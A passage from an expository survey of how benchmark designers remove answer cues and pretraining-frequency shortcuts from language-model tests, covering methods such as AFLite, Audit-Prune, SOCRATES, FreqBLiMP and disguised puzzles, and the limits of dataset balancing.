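| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Cutting the training data at random lowered RoBERTa's score by 4.3 points, so the loss of data explains only a small part of its 30-point drop. Filtering in rounds also mattered. When the researchers used a single model to delete the same number of items in one pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. The hypothesis-only score remained well above one third, but word cues aren't necessarily the reason. The filtered set has many more "neither" items than contradictions, so a model could raise its score by choosing "neither" more often.

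People also scored 10 points lower on the items that AFLite kept, which suggests that it deleted some that were easy for good reasons. One deleted item asks whether "A man smiles" follows from a sentence about a man in a green apron who smiles behind a food stand. It does, and a model that has learned what "follows" means should find the item easy. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. AFLite also kept an item with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its label is "neither", although many readers would say the hypothesis follows. A doubtful label is hard to predict, so it can help an item survive the filter.

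### Audit-Prune: deleting pairs that reinforce a named cue

Namjoo and colleagues took a narrower approach to TruthfulQA. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, uses only the six features of their audit, such as an answer's length and number of negations. It deletes whole pairs, so each remaining question still has one true and one false answer.

For each pair i and feature f, the algorithm subtracts the false answer's value from the true answer's and divides by the feature's standard deviation. Call this gap Δz(i,f), and let Δz̄(f) be its average over all the remaining pairs. The audit's logistic regression also gives each feature a weight, β(f). The score of a pair is

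b_i = Σ_f |β(f)| · |Δz(i,f)| · 1[Δz(i,f) and Δz̄(f) have the same sign]

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A pair therefore scores high if its answers differ on features the classifier relies on, and in the same direction as in most other pairs.

Suppose that true answers tend to contain more negations and more words than false ones, and that the weights are 0.8 for negations and 0.2 for length. Only differences that follow these trends add to a pair's score. In one pair, the true answer has 1.5 standard deviations more negations than the false one but is 0.5 standard deviations shorter, so the pair scores 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. In another pair, the true answer has 1.5 standard deviations fewer negations but is 0.5 standard deviations longer, so the pair scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The algorithm would delete the first pair and keep the second as a counterexample. The finished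 test still contains negations, but they are less informative about which answer is true.

The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Compute b_i for every remaining pair and delete the pair with the highest score.
2. Recompute the standard deviations, average gaps and weights, and rerun the audit with cross-validation.
3. Repeat until the audit's AUC is no higher than a chosen threshold, here 0.53.
4. Go through the deleted pairs and restore any that keep the AUC at or below the threshold. Repeat this until a full pass restores none.

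Deletion alone left 387 of the 790 pairs, and the add-back pass restored 89, for a total of 476. The AUC fell from 0.715 to 0.528, and the audit's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. Recomputing the scores after each deletion was necessary. When Namjoo and colleagues ranked all pairs once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they removed.

The algorithm does not guarantee the largest possible test. A threshold of 0.56 kept 536 pairs, but a looser one of 0.57 kept only 497. At a threshold of 0.55, scoring by b_i kept 492 pairs, while another scoring rule kept 559.

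The deletions also changed the mix of topics. All 37 categories still have at least one pair, but politics fell from ten pairs to one and superstitions from 22 to six. All eleven questions in a category about confusion over location were kept.

Namjoo and colleagues compared Audit-Prune with AFLite and random removal. They adapted AFLite to delete pairs, using embeddings of the answers without the questions. They also ranked 14 open models by accuracy on each subset and on the full benchmark, where a rank correlation of 1 means the same order:

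| 476 pairs chosen by | AUC of the six-feature audit | Rank correlation with the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Random removal | 0.715 | 0.961 |

AFLite removed more than half of the measurable leakage without receiving any of the six features. Audit-Prune removed more, but the researchers judged the subsets with the audit that Audit-Prune is designed to satisfy, which gave it the same kind of advantage that AFLite had on WinoGrande. The 0.528 shows that Audit-Prune reached its target, but the answers may still contain other cues.

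The rank correlation is lower than for a typical random subset but not unusually low, since 8% of the random subsets had a lower one. Perfect agreement would not be ideal, because if some models gained more from the cues than others, the ranks should change when the cues are removed.

### Testing the pruned set with reversed cues

To test the result on new material, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 questions about misconceptions in which the cues favor the false answer. The true answers are short, plain statements, while the false ones are longer, open with a negation and contain a hedge. For a question about juice cleanses, the false answer begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice". The researchers checked every pair against written sources.

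They then built classifiers to tell true answers from false ones. Each used a language model to convert an answer into an embedding and a logistic regression to classify it. They trained each classifier on the full TruthfulQA, on random subsets of 476 pairs and on the pruned 476. These are some of the accuracies on the reversed questions, where chance is 50%:

| Classifier based on | Full set | Random 476 | Pruned 476 |
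|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| The six features alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the nine classifiers based on language models did significantly better, by 11 to 21 points, when trained on the pruned set instead of the full one. Removing pairs at random did not produce such gains, so the improvement came from the algorithm's choice of pairs to delete. The other four classifiers showed no clear difference. Llama-3.2-3B scored 45%, still below chance, so some misleading signal probably remained. The classifier that used only the six features got every reversed question wrong even after training on the pruned set. The cue it learned was weak but still pointed in the old direction, and the reversed answers were extreme enough for a weak cue to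 decide every case.

The researchers used a second set of 131 questions to check whether pruning had removed useful information along with the cues. They asked for ordinary factual questions and answers, without any instructions to favour or reverse the cues. None of the nine classifiers' scores changed significantly. Seven scored slightly lower after training on the pruned set, but this could be chance, given so few questions, or due to less training data. The six-feature classifier improved from 59.5% to 67.9%.

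These experiments measure what a classifier learns from the pruned set, so they are indirect evidence of how well the set works as a test. They do show that a classifier learns the old cues less strongly from the pruned set than from a random sample of the same size.

### Iterative Bias Pruning and the hand-filtered VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite's loop to visual benchmarks. Their audit trains a model on text alone and gives each question a bias score based on how well the model answers that question when it is in the held-out fold. Their method, Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, then reruns the audit on the rest. It stops after deleting a set number of questions or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. The designer can also subtract the model's zero-shot score from each bias score, so that the ranking reflects patterns in the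 test rather than general knowledge.

They also released VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they made using a separate handwritten filter for each type of question instead of this algorithm. For questions about size, for example, they measured how close an object's size was to the average for its category, since typical sizes are easy to guess. The filters cut the benchmark from 5,130 questions to 2,362.

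The researchers tested both methods with a video model that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. On the hand-filtered set, its blind score, the score without the video, fell from 44.7 to 32.0. Its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, because it had also been getting many of the deleted questions right when it could see the video. The gap between the two scores, which shows how much the video helps, widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points:

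| Method | Questions removed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters | 54% | 16.7 |
| Automated, with the same share removed from every question type | 54% | 14.1 |
| Automated, with as many removed from each type as by hand | 54% | 14.5 and 14.7 (two runs) |
| Random removal | 54% | 12.2 to 12.4 |
| Automated, ranking only by answer format | 19.5% | 12.4 |

The hand-written filters removed 86% of one type of direction question but only 2% of an easier type, so part of their effect could come from changing the mix of question types. However, the automated run that removed the same share of every type left the mix almost unchanged, and its gap was still larger than the gap after random removal, so the choice of questions within each type made a difference.

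In the run that removed 19.5% of the questions, the average bias score fell steadily as the algorithm deleted them, but the gap did not change. A designer who looked only at the selecting model's scores would have considered this run a success.

The benefit also depended on the model. The gap for Cambrian-S, a video model built for spatial reasoning, grew from 19.2 to 26.0 points on the hand-filtered set, compared with 19.4 after random removal. For the five other models, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.2 points. The two models with large changes also had the highest blind scores before filtering, so removing text cues could lower their scores the most. Brown and colleagues have not rerun their audit on the filtered set, and they warn that deleting items can create new patterns in the answers.

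They also ran the algorithm on MMMU, where their audit had found few learnable patterns, so pruning should have little effect. From the 900 questions, they deleted the 100 multiple-choice questions with the highest scores, and the gap for the model LLaVA-OneVision-7B moved from 6.7 to 7.5. The gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 across 1,000 random removals of the same size, so pruning had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledge, because the same model's gap also hardly changed on the hand-filtered VSI-Bench, where the cues were strong.

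### Choosing between named features and learned embeddings

Because Audit-Prune uses named features, its deletions are easy to explain. A designer can say that a pair was removed because its true answer had two more negations than its false one, and others can object if they think the negations belong there. But the method ignores every cue outside its list. Namjoo and colleagues cite a language model that reached 83% on TruthfulQA after training on the answers alone, far above the accuracy their six features allow. Some of that accuracy comes from knowledge of the facts, but some may come from cues that nobody has named.

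Filters based on a trained model can catch such cues. Gardner and colleagues examined a subset of SNLI that other researchers had selected by how a model's predictions changed during training, without using a list of suspicious words. The subset had far fewer words significantly skewed towards one label than a random sample of the same size. The disadvantage is that these filters may also remove items that a model answers correctly from their meaning. AFLite's classifiers use RoBERTa embeddings, which contain information about both meaning and style, and cannot separate the two. A stronger model will more often answer correctly from the meaning of the item.

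Designers can reduce this problem by limiting the input to the model that selects items. A model without access to the video cannot use visual evidence to answer a spatial question, so a high score from the text alone points to a shortcut or prior knowledge. This works less well for TruthfulQA, where a model given only the answers may use factual knowledge to pick the true one.

The model used to select items also affects which ones are removed. Brown and colleagues compared the 200 VSI-Bench questions that their language model selected with the 1,000 that a random forest selected using hand-designed features. The two sets shared 68 questions, while random choice would give about 39. The language model almost never selected questions about object size, but the random forest selected 31% of them. Part of the difference may come from the scores, since only the language model's ranking subtracted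 what it had known before training. But replacing that language model with another also changed about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Brown and colleagues conclude that there is no single correct pruned set, and they let the designer decide whether to delete, rewrite or accept each flagged question.

Rewriting is sometimes the only good option, because deletion can balance a cue only if the test already contains counterexamples. Gardner and colleagues point out that filtering could effectively remove a word like "nobody", which appears in SNLI almost only in contradictions. The test would then no longer measure whether a model understands the word. To keep "nobody" in a balanced test, the designer has to write new items that use it under the other labels.

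## Controlling how often words and entity pairs occur in pretraining text

Even if a designer balances every feature of a test, a model may answer correctly only where the words, names or numbers were common in its pretraining text. Counting the test items would not reveal this cue, so the designer also needs information about the pretraining text to control it.

Arithmetic shows the problem clearly because the rule for multiplying two numbers is the same however common they are. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. Its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each number appears in it. They gave the model two solved examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Then they ranked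 the first numbers by frequency and calculated a performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

The model got 35.9% of the multiplications right. Its accuracy was 77.6 points higher on problems with the most common numbers than on those with the rarest, so it must have solved at least 77.6% of the first group and at most 22.4% of the second. Accuracy was over 20 points higher for 24 than for 23. Even the rarest of these numbers appeared millions of times in the pretraining text.

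Razeghi and colleagues also ranked problems by how often two numbers occur within five words of each other:

| | Average accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers together | Gap by first number and correct answer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |

The last column gives the strongest hint that the model may have partly recalled associations instead of calculating. The model was most reliable when the first number and the correct answer often appeared close together in its training text.

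Giving the model more solved examples didn't remove the effect in most cases. When it converted minutes to seconds, going from two examples to sixteen raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 58.4% but also widened the gap from 62.5 to 82.7 points. The gap disappeared only for converting decades to years, which just requires adding a zero. The model got 99.6% of these right with eight examples.

### Correlation and cause

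Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused the errors. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50 are common in text and also easy to multiply, so some gap would appear even in a model that calculated every answer. To find out whether frequency itself matters, researchers have to change the training text and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, did this with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text of OLMo-2, a family of open models, mentions France about three times as often. A model that picks the more familiar name therefore answers "France". This habit often pays off, because larger countries do tend to get more mentions. (The correlation between the logarithms of area and mentions is 0.62.)

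Researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters from scratch on ordinary text with a few correctly answered comparisons of country size added. At regular intervals, they checked what best predicted the models' choices. At first it was how often the training text mentioned each country, then the order of the countries in the question, and finally the countries' actual sizes. When the researchers selected training text that mentioned all countries about equally often, the early preference for frequently mentioned countries became much weaker and the models learned the comparison sooner.

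This is good evidence of a causal effect, but the subject matter changed along with the frequencies. To even out the mentions, Chan and colleagues had to choose different documents, with less about American politics and more about Madagascar, for instance.

They also examined saved versions of OLMo-2 from different points in its training. Early on, frequency was the best predictor of the 32-billion-parameter model's choices in 15 of 18 variants of the task. This model and the 13-billion-parameter one later learned to compare the areas of countries, but the two smaller models never did. The researchers could only observe these models, so the evidence at that scale is not causal.

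Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, manipulated the match between a training text and the vocabulary of a benchmark. They measured the match by unigram cross-entropy:

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the fraction of words in the benchmark that are w, P(w) is the corresponding fraction in the training text, and the sum runs over all words in the benchmark. A lower UCE means a closer match. If every benchmark word became twice as common in the training text, UCE would fall by one bit.

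They ranked the documents in DCLM, a large collection of web text, by how much each improved the match with seven benchmarks. They then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on equal-sized samples from the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of this ranking. Average accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose almost linearly as UCE fell, by about 14 points per bit. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, so the filter had not simply picked better documents in general.

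However, documents that share a benchmark's words also tend to share its subjects. A model trained on them may become familiar with the words and also learn facts that help it answer the questions. Kim and colleagues show that the choice of training text can raise a particular score without raising others, but they don't isolate the effect of word frequency.

### Building the same items at several frequencies

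In a test that compares pairs of countries, designers can choose the pairs so that the more frequently mentioned country is the right answer half the time. A model that always picks the more frequently mentioned country then scores 50%. In other tests, designers can write the same kind of item with common words and with rare words, and report the scores separately.

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) applies the second approach to BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark of English grammar. Each BLiMP item is a pair of similar sentences, only one of which is grammatical, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one the higher probability. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast, called paradigms, White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs in each of three frequency bands, or 201,000 in all. They replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives but left names and function words such as "this" unchanged.

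They defined the bands on the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word with a Zipf value of 3 occurs once per million words, and each additional point means a tenfold increase in frequency.

| Band | Zipf value | Occurrences per million words |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 3.5 to 5.5 | 3.2 to 316 |
| Rare | 2.4 to 3.2 | 0.25 to 1.6 |
| Very rare | 1.2 to 2.2 | 0.016 to 0.16 |

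The median word in the common band is about 160 times as frequent as the median word in the very rare one.

White and Arase assign each word to a frequency band by counting only the inflected form that appears in the sentence, so "walks", "walked" and "walking" are counted separately instead of being added together under "walk". This makes sense for a test of how models handle unfamiliar text, because a common verb can have forms that rarely appear in pretraining text.

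In *MORFES*, Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2026) test whether models can inflect Greek words by rule, so they prefer words whose forms a model is unlikely to have memorised. The dictionary form of a Greek verb is the first person singular ("I receive"), which can be rare even when the verb is common, so they add up the frequencies of each verb's basic forms in the present, imperfect and aorist (a past tense). They still couldn't use only rare words. Of their 500 words, 224 have a Zipf value of 3 or below and 254 fall between 3 and 4. Eight verbs are more common than that, mostly irregular ones such as "be" and "have" that a test of Greek verbs can hardly leave out.

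In FreqBLiMP, rare words made sentences much less probable for every model, but accuracy barely changed. These are some of the results for models without instruction training:

| Model | Common | Rare | Very rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% |

Across all seven such models, accuracy was 0.6 to 2.6 points lower in the very rare band than in the common one. Both sentences in a pair contain equally unusual words, so a model can assign a low probability to both and still assign the higher one to the correct sentence.

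The averages hide differences between paradigms. Accuracy rose slightly, by a median of 0.4 points, in contrasts that depend on word endings. Choosing "these dealerships" over "this dealerships", for example, doesn't require knowing what a dealership is. Accuracy fell most where the answer depends on knowledge of a particular word. Rejecting "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" requires knowing that nobody can "toil" a person. In another item, working out whom "herself" refers to requires knowing that a bhikkhuni, a Buddhist nun, is a woman.

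These percentages can't be transferred to reasoning tests, since choosing the more grammatical sentence takes no chain of inference. A designer could still use the method by writing the same logic puzzles with common and with rare nouns and comparing the scores. The results also suggest that rare adjectives in SimpleLogic, where their meanings are irrelevant, should do little to lower the score of a model that applies the rules. Rare words may lower scores more in an inference such as the one from "consists chiefly of alcohol" to "contains alcohol", where the answer depends on what the words mean.

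In the second case, therefore, a model may score lower on rare words because it relied on frequency, as the models tested by Cheng and colleagues seem to have done, or because it may not have learned what those words mean. To tell these apart, the designer could first ask the model to define each word and then score only the items whose words it defines correctly.

### Excluding entities that appear together

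Word frequency alone doesn't identify every item that a model can answer by association, because even rare names may always appear together, while some common names never appear in the same document. Co-occurrence matters most for questions that ask a model to combine two facts, because a training document that mentions both the subject and the answer may let the model skip a step.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test called SOCRATES to prevent this. Their introductory example asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The first step leads from Johansson to 1984, which they call the bridge entity, and the second leads from 1984 to the United States. The model must answer immediately, without writing down the bridge entity, so the test measures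 whether it can combine the facts internally.

A model could get this example right through either of two shortcuts:

- In a subject-object shortcut, the model has often read "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" in the same text and gives the country that goes with her name.
- In a relation-object shortcut, it has often read "United States" after phrases such as "in the country of" and would give that answer for anyone.

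The example would not qualify for SOCRATES because Johansson was also born in the United States. Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer have another well-known connection of this kind. They also excluded questions in which the subject's name reveals the bridge, as "University of Washington" reveals the country.

They built the test in three steps:

1. They took pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public database, choosing facts that are well known separately but that people rarely mention together.
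2. They turned these into about 100,000 test cases with handwritten sentence templates. Each case has one question for each fact and one that combines them.
3. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and deleted every case in which any name for the subject and any name for the answer appeared in the same document.

This left 7,232 cases, or about 7%.

The search deals only with subject-object shortcuts. To detect the other kind, Yang and colleagues removed the subject from each question and asked, for example, which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year "the person" was born. They dropped a case for any model that answered both this version and the full question correctly, listed several answers, or wrote out the bridge. The final score, which they call latent composability, is the share of combined questions that a model gets right among the remaining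 cases where it knows both facts.

They tested 41 models and give detailed results for two types of bridge:

| Bridge entity | Cases | Share of the test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| University | 58 | 0.8% | | |
| City | 33 | 0.5% | | |
| All | 7,232 | 100% | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The models could combine facts most of the time when the bridge was a country, but the test contains so few of these cases that the overall scores suggest they could hardly do so at all. If year and country bridges counted equally, both models would score about 45%. One question pattern, which asks who won a certain prize in the year a person was born, makes up 62% of the test.

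The filter produced much of this imbalance. It removed most questions about facts related to a person's country, because those facts often appear in the same document as the person's name. Questions about the winner of a prize awarded in the year a person was born remained, since the two names rarely appear together. Yang and colleagues recommend analysing each type of question separately, and a designer who wants a single score could also limit the number of year questions. The country score is based on at most 166 cases, but the difference is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

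They tentatively suggest that facts about countries may have appeared together, or already combined, more often in the training data. If so, pretraining frequency still affects the scores even though the subject and answer never appear together. In the internal states of a smaller model, Mistral 7B, they found the bridge more often for country questions than for year questions. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that models often retrieve the bridge but then fail to use it in later layers.

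The test counts only cases in which the model knows both facts, so missing facts don't explain the low scores. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it combined the facts correctly in 92.8% of cases, and scores with written reasoning varied much less between types of bridge. The 7.6% score measures only whether the model can combine facts without writing anything down, so a designer would learn little from it about whether the model can combine them at all.

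To test the precautions, Yang and colleagues built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but no protection against shortcuts. Scores on it were about three times as high. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the document search, because the second dataset also allowed guessable questions and questions whose answers contained the bridge. In an earlier test, Compositional Celebrities, the subject and answer of 85% of the questions appeared together at least once in Dolma, a public collection of training text.

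Excluding every pair of names that shares even one document is strict. A model probably learns very little from a long list that mentions both names once, so the search must have removed many harmless cases. A designer could keep more of them by allowing a few joint appearances, or by counting only names that occur close together, but would then have to show that the chosen limit is low enough.

All of these scores are for models from 2024. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a related experiment with newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says which of them each of three other people shares a birth year with, and asks when one of those others was born. The models were right at least 99.1% of the time when the prompt stated the year directly, but hardly did better than the 33.3% expected from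 guessing when they had to infer it from the shared birth year. The largest had a slight advantage, which mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of other text were added to the prompt.

In that experiment the model doesn't have to recall any facts, so the failure can't come from how often those facts appeared in training. The result supports the view that combining facts without writing out the steps is hard in itself, at least for models of this size. It is not evidence about the largest current models, which may do much better on SOCRATES than the models of 2024.

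### Disguising familiar problems

A designer can rewrite items that a model may recognise, rather than discard them, so that the solution stays the same but the wording no longer prompts a remembered answer. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, did this for two famous puzzles in the Mystery-Zebra benchmark whose solutions appear on many websites. In both puzzles, clues about five houses determine who lives where, what they drink and which pet they own, and the solver fills in a five-by-five grid.

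Beyer and Reed translated the clues into logical form, replaced the items and turned the clues back into sentences. In some versions they replaced whole categories, such as drinks with hobbies. In others they kept the categories but changed every item, so the yellow house became azure. The logic of the clues was the same in every version.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original "Einstein" puzzle almost perfectly. Their accuracy fell as more categories were replaced, and was close to 20%, the score for placing items at random, when all five were replaced. Changing every item within the old categories had the same effect. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, did well with up to two categories replaced and worse with more. In partly disguised puzzles, it got the unchanged rows right and made its mistakes in the changed ones, as one would expect if it remembered the published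 solution.

In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives some words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. A model that already knows the language can translate the phrases without working out the rules, so the researchers changed the language's spelling by swapping letters, in up to six ways for each problem.

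Khouja and colleagues couldn't swap letters at random. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is "-suz" when the last vowel of the word it is attached to is "o" or "u", but "-siz" when that vowel is "i" or "e". The eight Turkish vowels form four such pairs, and the two vowels in a pair take the same form of the suffix because they are pronounced in similar ways. The respelled problem may exchange one pair for another, but it has to keep each pair together or the rule becomes much harder to find. The researchers therefore wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for each problem. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad confirmed that a sample of the new versions could still be solved by the same steps.

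The best scores fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48% on the respelled ones.

### Lost shortcuts or added difficulty

A lower score on a disguised problem doesn't prove that the model used a shortcut on the original, because the disguise may also have made the problem harder to read. Khouja and colleagues investigated both explanations, and their results suggest that both contribute.

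Three findings suggest that respelling the problems took away a shortcut. First, when the researchers removed the information needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the answers right in the original spelling, compared with 2% in the new one. In some cases it had simply translated an English sentence into Welsh. Second, among the harder problems, respelling lowered scores more for languages with many speakers, which models are likely to know better. Third, scores fell by a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that were not yet online. The models couldn't have memorised those answers, so the advantage of the original spelling probably came from knowing the languages.

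Unusual spelling can also cause difficulty of its own. A familiar word often reaches the model as a single token or a few common word parts, but a respelled one tends to break up into odd fragments. To test whether this explained the drop, Khouja and colleagues made the model Aya-23-35B read the text letter by letter:

| | Normal tokens | Dashes between letters | One token per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
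| Original spelling | 8.7% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Changed spelling | 5.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Difference (points) | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

They conclude that tokenization isn't the main cause, because having the model read letter by letter didn't improve its scores on the respelled problems. It shrank the difference between the two spellings, but mostly by lowering the scores on the originals. Perhaps the normal tokens made the original text easier to process, or perhaps the model could use its knowledge of a language only when it read whole words. The scores were below 9%, too low to tell which explanation is right.

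A comparison with people gives a better estimate of the added difficulty. Khouja and colleagues gave 172 English speakers one of six easy problems, in either the original or the changed spelling. The participants were unlikely to know the language, so their scores were unlikely to depend on recognizing its words. Scores were still 5.7 percentage points lower on the respelled problems (16.0% versus 21.7%). The language models scored an average of 12.8 points lower on the same six problems when they were respelled, so added difficulty might account for about half of their drop.

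That division is rough. The problems were so hard that only half of the participants beat random guessing, and the estimated effect on people is barely distinguishable from zero. In another of the paper's analyses of the six problems, the average drop was 8.6 points for models and 5.8 for reasoning models, which is about the same as for people. There is therefore no sign that reasoning models lost more than people did on these problems. But the researchers had chosen languages that Google Translate mostly doesn't cover, so the models had little knowledge to lose either. On the problem about Japanese, by contrast, the average score fell by 59 points.

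Mystery-Zebra avoids much of the tokenization problem because its replacements are ordinary words. Beyer and Reed also tested the open models in their study on 4,250 newly generated puzzles, which no model could have seen. These models scored about the same on the disguised famous puzzles as on new puzzles of the same size, which suggests that the disguise added no difficulty of its own.

The study did not test the GPT models or DeepSeek R1, whose scores fell the most, on the new puzzles. Many of the open models' scores were also close to random guessing, so any extra difficulty would hardly show. All the disguised versions come from just two source puzzles, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. The study is still a good example of checking a disguise by comparing it with new problems of the same form and size. To keep reading difficulty constant, a designer can also choose replacements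 from the same Zipf band as the original words.

### When the training text is secret

All these methods would be more exact if designers knew what text each model was trained on, but most developers don't publish it. Designers therefore estimate frequencies from a proxy corpus, a searchable collection of text that they hope resembles the training text.

For single words, estimating frequency from a source other than the pretraining text works fairly well. White and Arase took their Zipf values from a general list of English word frequencies, not from the models' training text. Every model they tested assigned lower probability to sentences with words the list ranked as rarer, so the list must have ranked words in roughly the right order. Perros and colleagues estimated Greek frequencies from film and television subtitles. A word that is rare in subtitles may be common in legal or scientific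 text, so subtitles are probably a less reliable guide to word frequency in pretraining text.

Kim and colleagues compared four public collections and found that almost every word in their benchmarks occurred in all of them, but with different frequencies. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, matched the vocabulary of science questions best, while other collections were closer to everyday text. A test designer who relies on one collection may therefore misjudge which items are familiar to a model trained on another.

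A proxy has a more serious weakness for pairs of entities, because the designer needs to know that two names never appeared together. A joint appearance in a public collection is good evidence that the pair may have been in a model's training text, but failing to find one in 4.8 billion documents doesn't rule out a joint appearance in a document that only the developer has. Yang and colleagues extended their check to the whole web with Google Search, and the high scores on country questions persisted. They acknowledge that a developer could also have trained a model on text generated from a database of facts, which a web search would not find.

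Researchers can check co-occurrence exactly for some open models. The developers of OLMo 7B published its training text in training order, along with saved versions of the model from throughout training. Yang and colleagues found 110 cases in which the model answered the questions about both individual facts correctly at some point and didn't seem to be guessing. In 13 of them, it also answered the combined question correctly at some point, although the subject and the answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. This confirms that a model can combine facts without the shortcut, but gives little indication of how often larger models with secret training text do so.

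An exclusion based on a proxy also becomes less reliable over time, because new documents keep appearing, and the benchmark itself can be one of them. Yang and colleagues left the subjects' names out of the example questions in their paper to avoid this, but they also released the full dataset, which lists each subject next to its answer. The training data of a model trained after the release may include these pairs, so anyone who reuses the test has to repeat the search or generate new cases.

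## What balancing costs

A designer who keeps removing cues will eventually start removing the features that make the answers right. Even before then, balancing can discard useful knowledge, make a test less like ordinary language, favour some models over others and leave too few items for a precise score.

### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing a training set either leaves usable cues behind or removes what the model was supposed to learn. Their first example has four phrases, which a model must label as positive or negative:

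| | With "very" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | Positive | Negative |
| "bad" | Negative | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once under each label, so the set has single-feature balance. A model trained on it could learn how "not" works, but it could also memorise the four word pairs. A model that memorised the pairs would get "not very good" wrong, because it has learned that "very good" is positive. It could only guess at "good" alone.

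To prevent this, the designer would have to balance pairs of words as well. The second example shows where that leads. The XOR function takes two digits, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither digit alone predicts the output, but the pair always does. To balance the pairs too, the designer has to add each case again with the opposite output:

| Digits | Original output | Added output |
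|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Balancing every pair of input values in a table of XOR examples gives each input both outputs, so no model can learn XOR from the table. Similarly, no model can learn a task from a collection of texts if the designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing can remove all the misleading cues and keep enough information to learn from.

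Their argument is about training data, whereas a test set measures what a model has already learned. The original XOR table is a good test because a model that has learned the function gets all four cases right, while a model that uses only one digit gets two. The table with the added outputs is useless as a test, because half of its answers are wrong and any model that always gives the same answer to the same input scores 50%.

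For a test set, then, the argument only sets a limit: balancing must spare the combinations of features that determine the right answers. In the first example, the designer can get close to this limit by adding four phrases:

| | Alone | With "very" | With "not" | With "not very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative |
| "bad" | Negative | Negative | Positive | Positive |

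Each word is still balanced, and "very good" now occurs in one positive and one negative phrase. The label depends only on whether "not" accompanies "good" or "bad", which determines what the phrase means. Balancing that as well would require labeling "not good" as positive.

In real text, designers rarely know so exactly which combinations carry the meaning. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that filtering with ever stronger models has the same result as the second XOR table. The items that a fully capable model cannot solve contain no signal it could use. In a test, many of those items would have wrong or arbitrary labels.

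### Cues that are also knowledge

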